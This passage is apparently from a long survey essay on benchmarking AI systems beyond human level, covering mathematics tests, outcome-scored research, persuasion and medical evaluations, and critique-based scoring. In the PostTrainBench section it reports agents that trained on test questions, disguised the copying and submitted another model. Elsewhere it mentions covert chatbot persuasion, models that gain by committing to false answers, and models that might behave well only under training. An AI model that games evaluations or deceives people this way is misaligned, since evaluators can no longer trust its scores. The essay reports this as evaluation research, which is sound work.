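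The medallists argue that famous problems served as landmarks. Solving one was a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians could end up with more answers but less understanding. The medallists also complain of rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work, and they worry about students, who learn by working on problems chosen to develop their skills.

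Solving a famous problem may be weaker evidence of new ideas when a machine does it than when a person does, because the machine might combine known methods on a huge scale. Bloom makes a similar point about FrontierMath: Open Problems, and advises people to read the solutions and the experts' comments on them as well as the scores. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark only measures solving problems, although finding the right question is the harder part of much research mathematics.

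In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He says people can work to understand a machine's proof as they do a colleague's. Nguyen's employer is one of the companies in the race, but his point about long human proofs is correct.

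M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim but thinks the medallists should look at their own institutions. Universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of results they publish. Doğan finds it odd to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well by its standard.

Some mathematicians have found ideas worth studying in the AI proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that two of OpenAI's October solutions, to very different problems, used a technique from his papers, and he calls both solutions deeply creative. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways. This supports publishing the results, but it also supports the medallists' main point, because the benefit depends on people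 having the time and the wish to understand the ideas.

The complaints about credit and haste seem justified, and companies could fix much of the problem. First Proof's reviewers judged that GPT-6 Astra cited earlier work adequately in only 4 of its 10 solutions. A system built on the same model did so in 7, so better citations are possible. OpenAI has promised to improve its citations and explanations and to fund workshops on major AI results. When AI solves a problem, Epoch AI tells the mathematicians who proposed it, so that they can help explain the solution.

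The complaint that testing uses up the problems is harder to answer. Each problem can be solved for the first time only once, and once an AI has solved it, a student who might have learned from the attempt loses the chance. A benchmark of 68 problems does little damage compared with a company trying 4,000, and someone would probably have tried AI on the famous ones anyway. First Proof avoids using up open problems by choosing ones that mathematicians have already solved in private, so it can't test whether a system can solve something that no person has.

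## Research, persuasion and medicine scored by measured results

Evaluators can score some tasks by measuring the result, such as the length of a delivery route, the speed of a program, the money a fundraiser brings in or the number of patients who recover. Unlike a proof, which is either correct or not, these results vary by degree, and evaluators can tell that one route is shorter than another even if nobody knows the shortest. They therefore don't need an answer key or an expert's opinion, and they can use the same measure when a system beats the best human result.

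### Three benchmarks with room above the human mark

Epoch AI names three benchmarks that need not count as saturated when a system reaches the human level: PostTrainBench, ALE-Bench and AlgoTune.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, tested whether AI agents, which are models that work through a task with software tools, can do post-training. This is the stage of development that turns a raw text-predicting model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small raw model, one graphics card and ten hours, and tries to raise the model's score on one of seven existing tests. The testers repeat this with four raw models and average the results, weighting each test by

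weight = 1 / (score of the released models − score of the raw models)

The released models are the versions that the developers post-trained themselves. They score 27.5 points more than the raw models on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, and 83.5 points more on a test of calling software functions. A point gained on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained on the function-calling test.

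The human reference score is 51.1%, the average for the released models, while the raw models average 7.5%. In March 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that improved on earlier results, one of them by recording what it learned from each attempt to prepare training data.

An agent that scored above 51.1% would not have beaten the developers at their own task, because they wanted assistants that were good at many things, while an agent can concentrate on one test. For example, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. PostTrainBench also relies partly on answer keys, since GPQA is one of its seven tests.

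*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problems from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one problem, a program chooses from a large set of pickups and deliveries and plans the shortest route it can. About 1,000 people enter a typical contest, and the longer contests last one to two weeks. The benchmark ranks an AI system's program among the human entries and converts the rank into points, usually between 0 and 3,500.

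Because the points depend on rank, a program that narrowly beats every contestant gets as many as one that beats them easily, although their route lengths would still differ. Contestants often improve on the winning entry after a contest ends, so even the best human result depends on the time allowed. Sakana AI, which built the benchmark with AtCoder, reports that its agent tuned one contest program in such detail that a person would take too long to do it by hand.

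Press, Amos and colleagues (2025) object in *AlgoTune* that most tests use tasks people have already solved. Their benchmark measures how much a model can speed up code. According to Epoch AI, it has 154 tasks, including file compression and encryption. In each task, the model repeatedly edits a program while the test software checks the program's output and keeps the fastest correct version. The score is the program's speed relative to a function from a standard software library. Press and colleagues found an average speed-up of 1.58 times, which came from surface-level changes rather than new algorithms.

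| Benchmark | What the score measures | Human reference | An early AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Test scores of the model the agent trained | 51.1% (released models) | 23.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ALE-Bench | Rank among contest entries, as points | 1,260 (average contestant) | 1,044 (OpenAI's o3) |
| AlgoTune | Speed relative to library code | 1.0 | 1.58 |

These three human baselines are very different. Beating the average contestant is well short of superhuman performance. Beating a library function may be too, because the function has to support many uses, and a specialist optimising only for speed on these tests might also beat it.

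Epoch AI argues that such benchmarks will always be relevant, because there will be resources to save even if AI does all the work. That is probably true of optimisation in general, but each task has a best possible answer, and scores will bunch together as systems approach it. The problem itself sets this limit, so it may be far above what people can do.

Agents can also raise their measured scores by cheating. Some PostTrainBench agents trained their models on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs, and once renamed functions in a way that disguised the copying. Another agent failed to train its model and submitted the developer's released version instead. The testers use a language model to check for violations, and give cheating runs the raw model's score. Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents find more loopholes, though Gemini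 3.1 Pro came second with no violations.

### Choosing experiments

AI companies want to know whether models can do AI research, and part of that work is deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics card.

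Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding assistant and the same limits, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the baseline attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

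Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and models did far better on some than on others. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. These results are good evidence that the model beat these experts, but the best of about three people per task may be well below the best in the world.

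The efficiency ratio also has a ceiling. Once a model passes the expert's final result, its score depends only on how long it took to get there, not on any further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this by comparing the newest models with an older one, Claude Opus 5.0, and converting the result into human units. Researchers similarly estimated AlphaZero's Go rating through weaker programs, and an error at any step carries through to the final figure.

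They also compared final results without regard to computing time. Measured by efficiency, the leading models' performance has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final results, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends come from the same runs, so forecasts of AI progress could differ greatly depending on which measure they used.

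A language model checked 540 of the AI submissions for original ideas and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either. The tasks may not have required invention, or 40 hours on one graphics card may not have been enough for it.

### Taking the instructions away

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much less independence in *ASI-Bench*, a benchmark named after artificial superintelligence. It contains 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, each in four versions with the same goal, data and scoring. In one project, a system studies recordings of a changing two-dimensional pattern and predicts how the pattern will look later.

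| Version | What the system receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The equations and a detailed procedure | 50.9 |
| B2 | A description of suitable methods | 29.1 |
| B3 | Only the goal and the data | 26.6 |
| B4 | The goal, the data and irrelevant information | 27.0 |

Across 18 combinations of models and harnesses, removing the detailed procedure lowered scores by an average of 21.8 points, and removing the method as well lowered them by only another 2.5. The systems seem to have had more trouble turning a method into working research than choosing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest without guidance, with 51.6 on B3, down from 71.8 on B1. The study did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

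These scores can't be compared directly with TasteVal's, because one benchmark measures models against people and the other against a perfect score. The difference in feedback probably matters too. TasteVal's models received a score after each successful experiment and could keep whatever worked, while a system on B3 has to judge for itself whether its approach is working.

Despite its name, ASI-Bench is poorly suited to measuring superhuman research. The benchmark scores each project against a reference result, so a system that found a better analysis than the project's author might gain nothing or even lose marks. Zhou and colleagues also report no human scores. Scientists would presumably do worse without instructions too, but the benchmark can't show whether their scores would drop less than those of AI systems.

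### Changing people's minds

Anyone can measure whether an argument changed a listener's mind, even without the expertise to judge the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

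The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table gives the change in agreement compared with the control group.

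| Persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI won partly because it wrote more and faster. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI is better than these experts at persuading people by text under its normal conditions, but the experiments don't show that it argues better at similar length and speed. Because nobody running an influence campaign would slow the model down, safety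 evaluators should care more about the normal conditions.

In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

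At a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The scores also did not measure whether claims were true. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, so a system could probably score well by making things up.

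### One point or 21

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for something else. They built a chatbot service, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

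Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). One open conversation moved it by 21 points (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 24.9). On a more precise scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was probably real but about a tenth as large as the open one.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject of basic income, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered it. Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference between the covert and open effects. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for it, the covert effect doubled but was still only about a fifth of the open one. The passages on basic income came to about 54 words per covert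 conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old when the researchers measured their effect. The covert effect was about three times the overall figure among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, though the researchers warn against treating that as a causal estimate.

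Evaluators should use the open conversation to measure what a model can do once it has a user's attention, but they need the eight-week figure, or a similar estimate, to predict how a secretly biased chatbot would affect an election. Velez and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring how often persuasion reaches users as well as how well it works. The effect could exceed 1 point, though, because their chatbot was deliberately restrained and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. A more aggressive chatbot would also be easier to detect, since users rated even this mild version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

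### Waiting to see who falls ill

Medicine needs measured outcomes more than most fields, because so many of its answer keys are based on doctors' opinions. In Manheim's example, a system loses marks for detecting a cancer that no doctor can yet see. Suppose radiologists pass 1,000 scans as clear and a system flags 30 of them. Scored against the radiologists' readings, all 30 flags are false alarms. A year later, 12 of the flagged patients and 3 of the other 970 have cancer that doctors can detect. The system had found 12 of the 15 cancers the radiologists missed, with 18 false alarms.

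Evaluators would have to follow all 1,000 patients to learn this. If they checked only the 30 it flagged, they would not find the three cancers the system also missed. They would need to examine flagged and unflagged patients equally carefully, since doctors who look harder at flagged patients will find more disease in them.

Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in less than a year, so the results of a year-long study could describe a model that hospitals no longer use. For diagnosis, evaluators can avoid the wait by running a new system on old scans from patients whose later health is already on record. Treatment is harder to test this way because old records show how patients did on the drug they received, not how they would have done on a drug the system chose instead.

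Testing treatments therefore means giving them to people. A randomised trial is easiest to justify when doctors don't know which of two options is better. Manheim's worrying case is an AI system recommending a treatment that doctors believe is wrong, and an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a trial based only on that recommendation. Evaluators could start with choices between approved drugs on which doctors already disagree, and move to more unusual advice only if the system's record justified it. Diagnosis raises a similar problem, because once a system's warnings have often proved right, doctors can't ethically ignore one just to see whether a tumour appears.

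As with persuasion, the conclusion can depend on which outcome is measured. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so a system could find many tumours without saving any lives. Counting deaths avoids this problem but takes more patients and more years.

*Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that researchers writing in Nature Medicine consider current benchmarks inadequate for evaluating medical superintelligence. They want standardised tests, with tasks as complex as real clinical work, before hospitals use such systems. More realistic tasks would help, but they won't solve Manheim's problem if doctors' opinions still decide the score.

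### Do these tests favour what is easy to measure?

A model may do well on tasks with a numerical measure of success but badly on tasks where nobody has defined success. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, tests with measured results will overstate how useful AI is for most work, by a wider margin each year.

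TasteVal is open to this criticism. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a program can score reliably, usually in under ten minutes. To see how much this helped the models, they hid the scoring rule and the scores on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The experts had been able to see their scores, which puts the models at a disadvantage in this comparison, and with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that having a clear score about doubles the models' efficiency relative to the experts.

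The two models lost a similar share of their efficiency, although one was much more capable. This result doesn't support the idea that the gap is growing, but two models and four tasks are far too few to settle the question.

The objection applies less to persuasion and medicine, where measuring results takes thousands of participants or years of follow-up. This slowness may even make the tests more trustworthy, because a developer can train a model repeatedly on a task that a computer scores in minutes, but not on one whose result arrives a year later. Models will probably improve fastest on tasks that are quick and cheap to score, so evaluators shouldn't assume that this progress carries over to tasks that take longer to score.

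Some work has no good outcome to measure. Anthropic's TASTE, a different benchmark from TasteVal, tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 pairs, and its answer key is based on the preferences of experienced researchers, who agree with the key about 77% of the time. Evaluators could instead carry out both projects and compare the findings, but that might take months for each pair, and people would still have to decide which findings were worth more.

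## Models that write and dispute each other's test questions

Evaluators can use proofs, games and measured results to score a system that knows more than they do, but many tasks have none of these. For those tasks, they could have AI models write questions for each other and search each other's answers for mistakes.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, developed this idea into a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. They list four conditions, any one of which can stop ordinary benchmarks from working:

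- People can't reliably write questions that are hard for the leading models.
- Nobody has a trustworthy answer key, and people can't practically check an answer that a model proposes.
- People can't judge a complex answer as a whole.
- People can't say how hard a question is, because they can't tell a difficult question from an ambiguous or impossible one.

Some of this is already happening, as the errors in FrontierMath's answer key show.

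Marro and colleagues don't think formal proof languages such as Lean will solve the problem. They correctly point out that many tasks are hard to formalise and that formal statements can be wrong. They also argue that if a model writes a formal proof too long for anyone to read, people have to trust the model. This argument is less convincing, because people only have to trust Lean's small checking program, which works the same way whoever wrote the proof.

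### Correct until someone finds the error

Confirming every step of a 50-page proof may be infeasible, but it is much easier to check a claim that one particular step divides by zero. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an answer therefore counts as correct if no rival model points out a specific error that a judge with limited time can confirm. The error must be locally checkable, meaning that the judge can see it from a short excerpt of the answer. Counterexamples, algebra mistakes, internal contradictions and test cases that a program fails all qualify.

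An error confirmed by a careful judge proves that the answer is wrong, but an answer in which nobody has found an error yet may still be wrong.

The test has five steps:

1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and the answer. One confirmed fault is enough to reject the question, and the author gets up to five attempts to write a valid one.
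3. The other models answer the questions that survive. The question's author must either accept each answer or point out an error in it.
4. The two models can debate the alleged error for up to five turns each. All the models not involved then judge the claim, and a unanimous verdict is final.
5. If the judges disagree, people decide.

The author can also object that an answer is too unclear to check in a reasonable time, and wins the point if the judges agree.

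In one dispute in the paper, the answering model confused two mathematical quantities, the trace norm and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The critic pointed this out and the answering model conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 voted against it, despite calling it valid in its written explanation.

### Turning disputes into scores

The scores come from the ability and difficulty model, with difficulty divided into two parts:

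P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a − d)))

Here b is the answering model's strength at answering, a is the question-writing model's strength at setting questions, and d is how much harder this question is than that model's typical question. Suppose b is 2 and a is 0.5. If the question is typical, d is 0 and the answer has an 82% chance of surviving. If d is 2, the chance falls to 38%. A computer estimates all three numbers from the results, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

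Question-setting strength depends on how well a model writes hard questions and how well it spots errors in the answers. When a model accepts an answer to its question, either the question was easy or the model missed a mistake, and the result doesn't show which. Marro and colleagues therefore warn against treating question-setting strength as a measure of general ability, though they do interpret answering strength that way.

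### Eight models and 44 fields of mathematics

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5, which was three years old, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models were to answer each question, for a total of 2,464 possible answers.

Many of the weaker models' questions were invalid. The four strongest models wrote a valid question in every field, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 8. The 271 valid questions gave 1,897 pairings of a question with an answering model. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers and disputed about 620. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of these challenges and rejected 10, leaving 44 for people to decide.

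The human judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They averaged roughly half an hour per claim, spending about 90 hours on 186 claims, including those from pilot studies. Using the models cost about $3,300.

The ranking by answering strength had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same order) with the models' rankings on three mathematics contests from 2025. This agreement could come largely from separating strong models from weak ones. On the contests, the four strong models scored between 82% and 98%, and the four weak ones between 1% and 28%. A method that put the strong group above the weak group, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average correlation of about 0.76, which is within the confidence intervals for all three correlations.

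The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method can rank models of similar strength, which is what evaluators usually need. The contest results can't show whether it can, either. On one of the contests, AIME, the four strong models scored within seven points of each other, with margins of error of about four to six points.

Marro and colleagues' scores did predict results on questions left out of the calculation, with 92% accuracy compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result. But accurate prediction is also easier when some models are so much stronger than others.

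The questions were also too easy for the best models. Marro and colleagues checked the answers with GPT-5.4, which is stronger than any of the eight models, and it marked the strong models' answers 97% to 99% correct. A typical question was to find the singular points and genus of a given curve, a standard exercise in algebraic geometry. The method may still work on harder questions, but this experiment didn't test it under the conditions it was designed for.

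### Weak judges as stand-ins for people

Nobody can yet observe people judging systems that are far better than they are across mathematics, so Marro and colleagues used weak models as a substitute. They let each of the eight models replace people as the final judge. Each resulting ranking of the answering models either matched the original or differed by one swap of adjacent models. On their project website, they conclude informally that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

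One problem with this argument is that people had decided only 44 of the disputes over answers, about 2% of the 1,897 pairings, and 17 claims about whether questions were valid. Changing the judge for so few decisions could hardly reorder eight models of such different strengths.

In addition, almost all the claims were valid. The judges upheld 566 of the 576 claims on which they agreed, so a judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have done nearly as well. The same problem affects another result. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95% of critiques. The paper gives a second accuracy measure for these verdicts, and the two figures together imply that nearly all of them were the same, so a program that always gave that verdict would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often.

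The debates also helped the judges, who were instructed to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation of the claim. A judge who couldn't follow the mathematics could still notice a concession, but a system trying to hide a mistake would presumably not concede.

People may well be able to check specific claims about work they couldn't have done themselves, as mathematicians do when they referee each other's papers. But the experiment doesn't show how well people would do against a system that argues skilfully for something false, which is the case that matters most for safety.

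### Errors that models share

Seven models check the question author's answer, but only the author checks the answers other models give. If the author and the answering model share a blind spot, a wrong answer can pass. To find out how often this happened, Marro and colleagues looked for answers to the same question that had passed but contradicted each other, since at least one of them had to be wrong.

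GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of strong models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. The low rate is reasonable evidence that strong models rarely give conflicting wrong answers, but this check can't detect two models making the same mistake. Consistency checks on a single model have the same weakness.

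There is good evidence that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one dataset of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

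Part of that agreement may come from errors in the answer key of MMLU, the source of the questions. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake. This matters most for the best models, because they make few real mistakes. Errors in the key probably don't explain the whole effect, which also appeared when models rated job applicants.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because the judge accepted mistakes it would have made itself. It also lowered the scores of models stronger than the judge, which lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong. Manheim describes grandmasters similarly marking down chess programs for moves that were better than their own.

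A panel of judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39 between them, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes, and the six judges that Marro and colleagues used per dispute would be worth about two.

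In Kohli's study, the judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, that figure would have been above 99.9%. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. People often disagree about such questions, whereas a claimed error in algebra is usually either there or not. Unanimous verdicts may therefore be more reliable in mathematics, but Kohli's result is a good reason to check them.

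Using different kinds of judge may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against written criteria, and found that their errors were correlated too. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data for online shops. The panel did better than any single judge, even though its 21 votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. In Kohli's study, by contrast, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

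These findings show a weakness in the rule that sends only split decisions to people. If all the judges are wrong in the same way, they agree, and nobody reviews the verdict. Evaluators could reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts and accepted answers. At half an hour each, 100 extra checks would take about 50 hours.

### Subjects without a single wrong step

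Critique-Resilient Benchmarking works best in mathematics and programming, where a wrong answer usually contains a specific mistake. One treatment plan can be worse than another without containing one. A doctor could confirm that a plan includes a dangerous dose, but not that a different drug would have given the patient two more years of life. Marro and colleagues caution against using the method where errors can't be confirmed by checking a specific part of an answer, and leave open whether it could apply to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

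Even in mathematics, the rule about unclear answers could lower a superhuman system's score, because a model loses the point if no judge can follow its correct proof. Rewarding clear explanations is reasonable, and without some such rule a model could win by writing nonsense that nobody can refute. But the rule also makes the score depend partly on what the judges can understand.

A better critic may also refute an answer next year that today's critics could not. Marro and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because evaluators can run stronger critics on the existing questions and update the scores without writing a new test. This is a fair reply, since an ordinary answer key can also contain mistakes that nobody notices for years. But a published score can change even though the model hasn't, so reports should name the critics and judges.

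Marro and colleagues also acknowledge the more serious possibility that models could learn to make errors judges with limited time can't detect. The test would then give false reassurance. They say evaluators will need a completely different approach if people can no longer check even small claims.

### Duels with checkable answers

Mathematicians have tested each other in this way for centuries. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) describes a 1535 contest in Venice in which Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each left 30 problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

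In MathDuels, 19 models each wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. Each problem has a single mathematical expression as its answer, so a program can compare answers without judging the reasoning behind them. A model's overall rating is the average of its ratings for solving and writing problems. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because its problems were the hardest.

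Xu and colleagues hope that the test won't saturate, because stronger models will write harder problems. The results give this some support: 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other problems. However, 39% of the valid problems were solved by every solver, so writing problems that are hard for the best models seems to be difficult for models too.

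A separate check takes place only if at least one solver disagrees with the author's answer. If every solver makes the same mistake as the author, the mistake goes unnoticed. The solvers then look more capable than they are, though their ranking isn't affected because they all get the mark. The ranking is distorted when one model is right, the others share an error, and the checker accepts the majority's answer.

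The checker was GPT-5.4, which was also the top-rated solver. When Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. They disagreed on two answers, and each model was wrong once. The choice of checker evidently made little difference, but this comparison can't rule out errors that both models make.

*The Token Games* (2026) avoids some of these problems by having models write logic puzzles for each other as programs. Running the program shows whether a solution is right, so no model has to judge it.

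### An exam for people

The February 2026 blog post *Measuring ASI* proposes a test for artificial superintelligence that reverses the usual exam. The AI writes questions that even experts with search engines and other AI models can't answer. The AI must have the answers, and people must be able to check them and easily understand them. According to the post, an AI that could do this would obviously be superintelligent.

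These rules have a loophole. A computer can easily multiply two large primes and ask people to find them from the product. If the primes are large enough, nobody can do this in a reasonable time, though the answer is easy to check. Such a question shows only that whoever set it kept the primes secret. The post's author soon added a rule that the AI must also be able to solve its own test without the answer key. A reader similarly suggested that a different AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, should be able to solve it.

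The post's author tried the idea on two models before adding that rule, and both failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a question that required guessing a 20-word sentence from its initials, its Scrabble score and the sum of its character codes. Many other sentences would presumably fit, so a person could meet every condition and still not match the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 presented ten words as examples of a hidden rule, then found that the first word broke it.

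The exam's best feature is that people don't have to write the questions. But establishing that people can't answer them takes experts who are willing to try. The claim about superintelligence also seems too strong. The post gives a proof of an unproven conjecture as an example of a good question, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to meeting that standard by settling several Erdős conjectures. Yet its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still gets some of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong. Passing the reversed exam would be strong evidence of superhuman ability at only one kind of task.

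### Rewarding disagreement

SepaRank, a newer scheme described in *How to Measure Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026), uses no judge and tries to make secret-based questions worthless. One model writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Five other models each estimate the probability that the committed answer is yes. They score well if their estimates are accurate, and the model that wrote the question scores well if the estimates differ widely.

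The model that writes a question earns a high score when only some models can work out the answer, because their forecasts then differ. It earns nothing for asking whether it is thinking of an odd number, because the only sensible forecast is 50%. Han and colleagues argue that this scoring lets models of any ability test each other, even on subjects where nobody can check the answer.

Han and colleagues tried SepaRank on 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds, with the models' reasoning turned down or off to save money. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on other benchmarks. As in the study by Marro and colleagues, the models differed widely in strength, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Han and colleagues call the results preliminary and say the confidence intervals are wide.

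The main flaw is that the other models have to predict the answer that the question's author, also a model, committed to, and that answer may be false. In one game, a model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". In another version, the author writes a short program and commits to an answer for what it outputs. Authors who committed to a false output earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones, perhaps because some models worked out the true output while others expected a trick. GPT-5.5 came first and was the least honest author. Claude Opus 4.8, which was honest 97.5% of the time and put helpful comments in 92% of its programs, ranked lower than expected.

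Skill at deception is worth measuring in a safety evaluation, but a capability score that mixes it with reasoning is hard to interpret. For programs, the organisers could fix this by scoring forecasts against the program's actual output. For questions in ordinary language, they would need a judge to decide the true answer, and SepaRank was designed to work without one.

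## Checking behaviour that people cannot judge, tried with weaker judges

Safety evaluators want to know whether a system tells the truth and follows instructions, as well as what it can do. People can check this on simple tasks, such as summarising a two-page letter, which they can read themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a much harder example, a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Evaluators would have to infer all this from how the model behaves on tasks they can check.

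### Does good conduct carry over?

Training methods give one reason to doubt that inference. Developers reward answers that people, or other models, rate highly. If the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, the model may learn to give answers that only look good. Such a model could pass every honesty test that people can mark and still mislead them about the million lines of code. A model might also behave well during training because it detects that it is being trained.

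Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Its supervisors then only have to get it to use what it already knows, and incomplete or partly wrong guidance might be enough for that.

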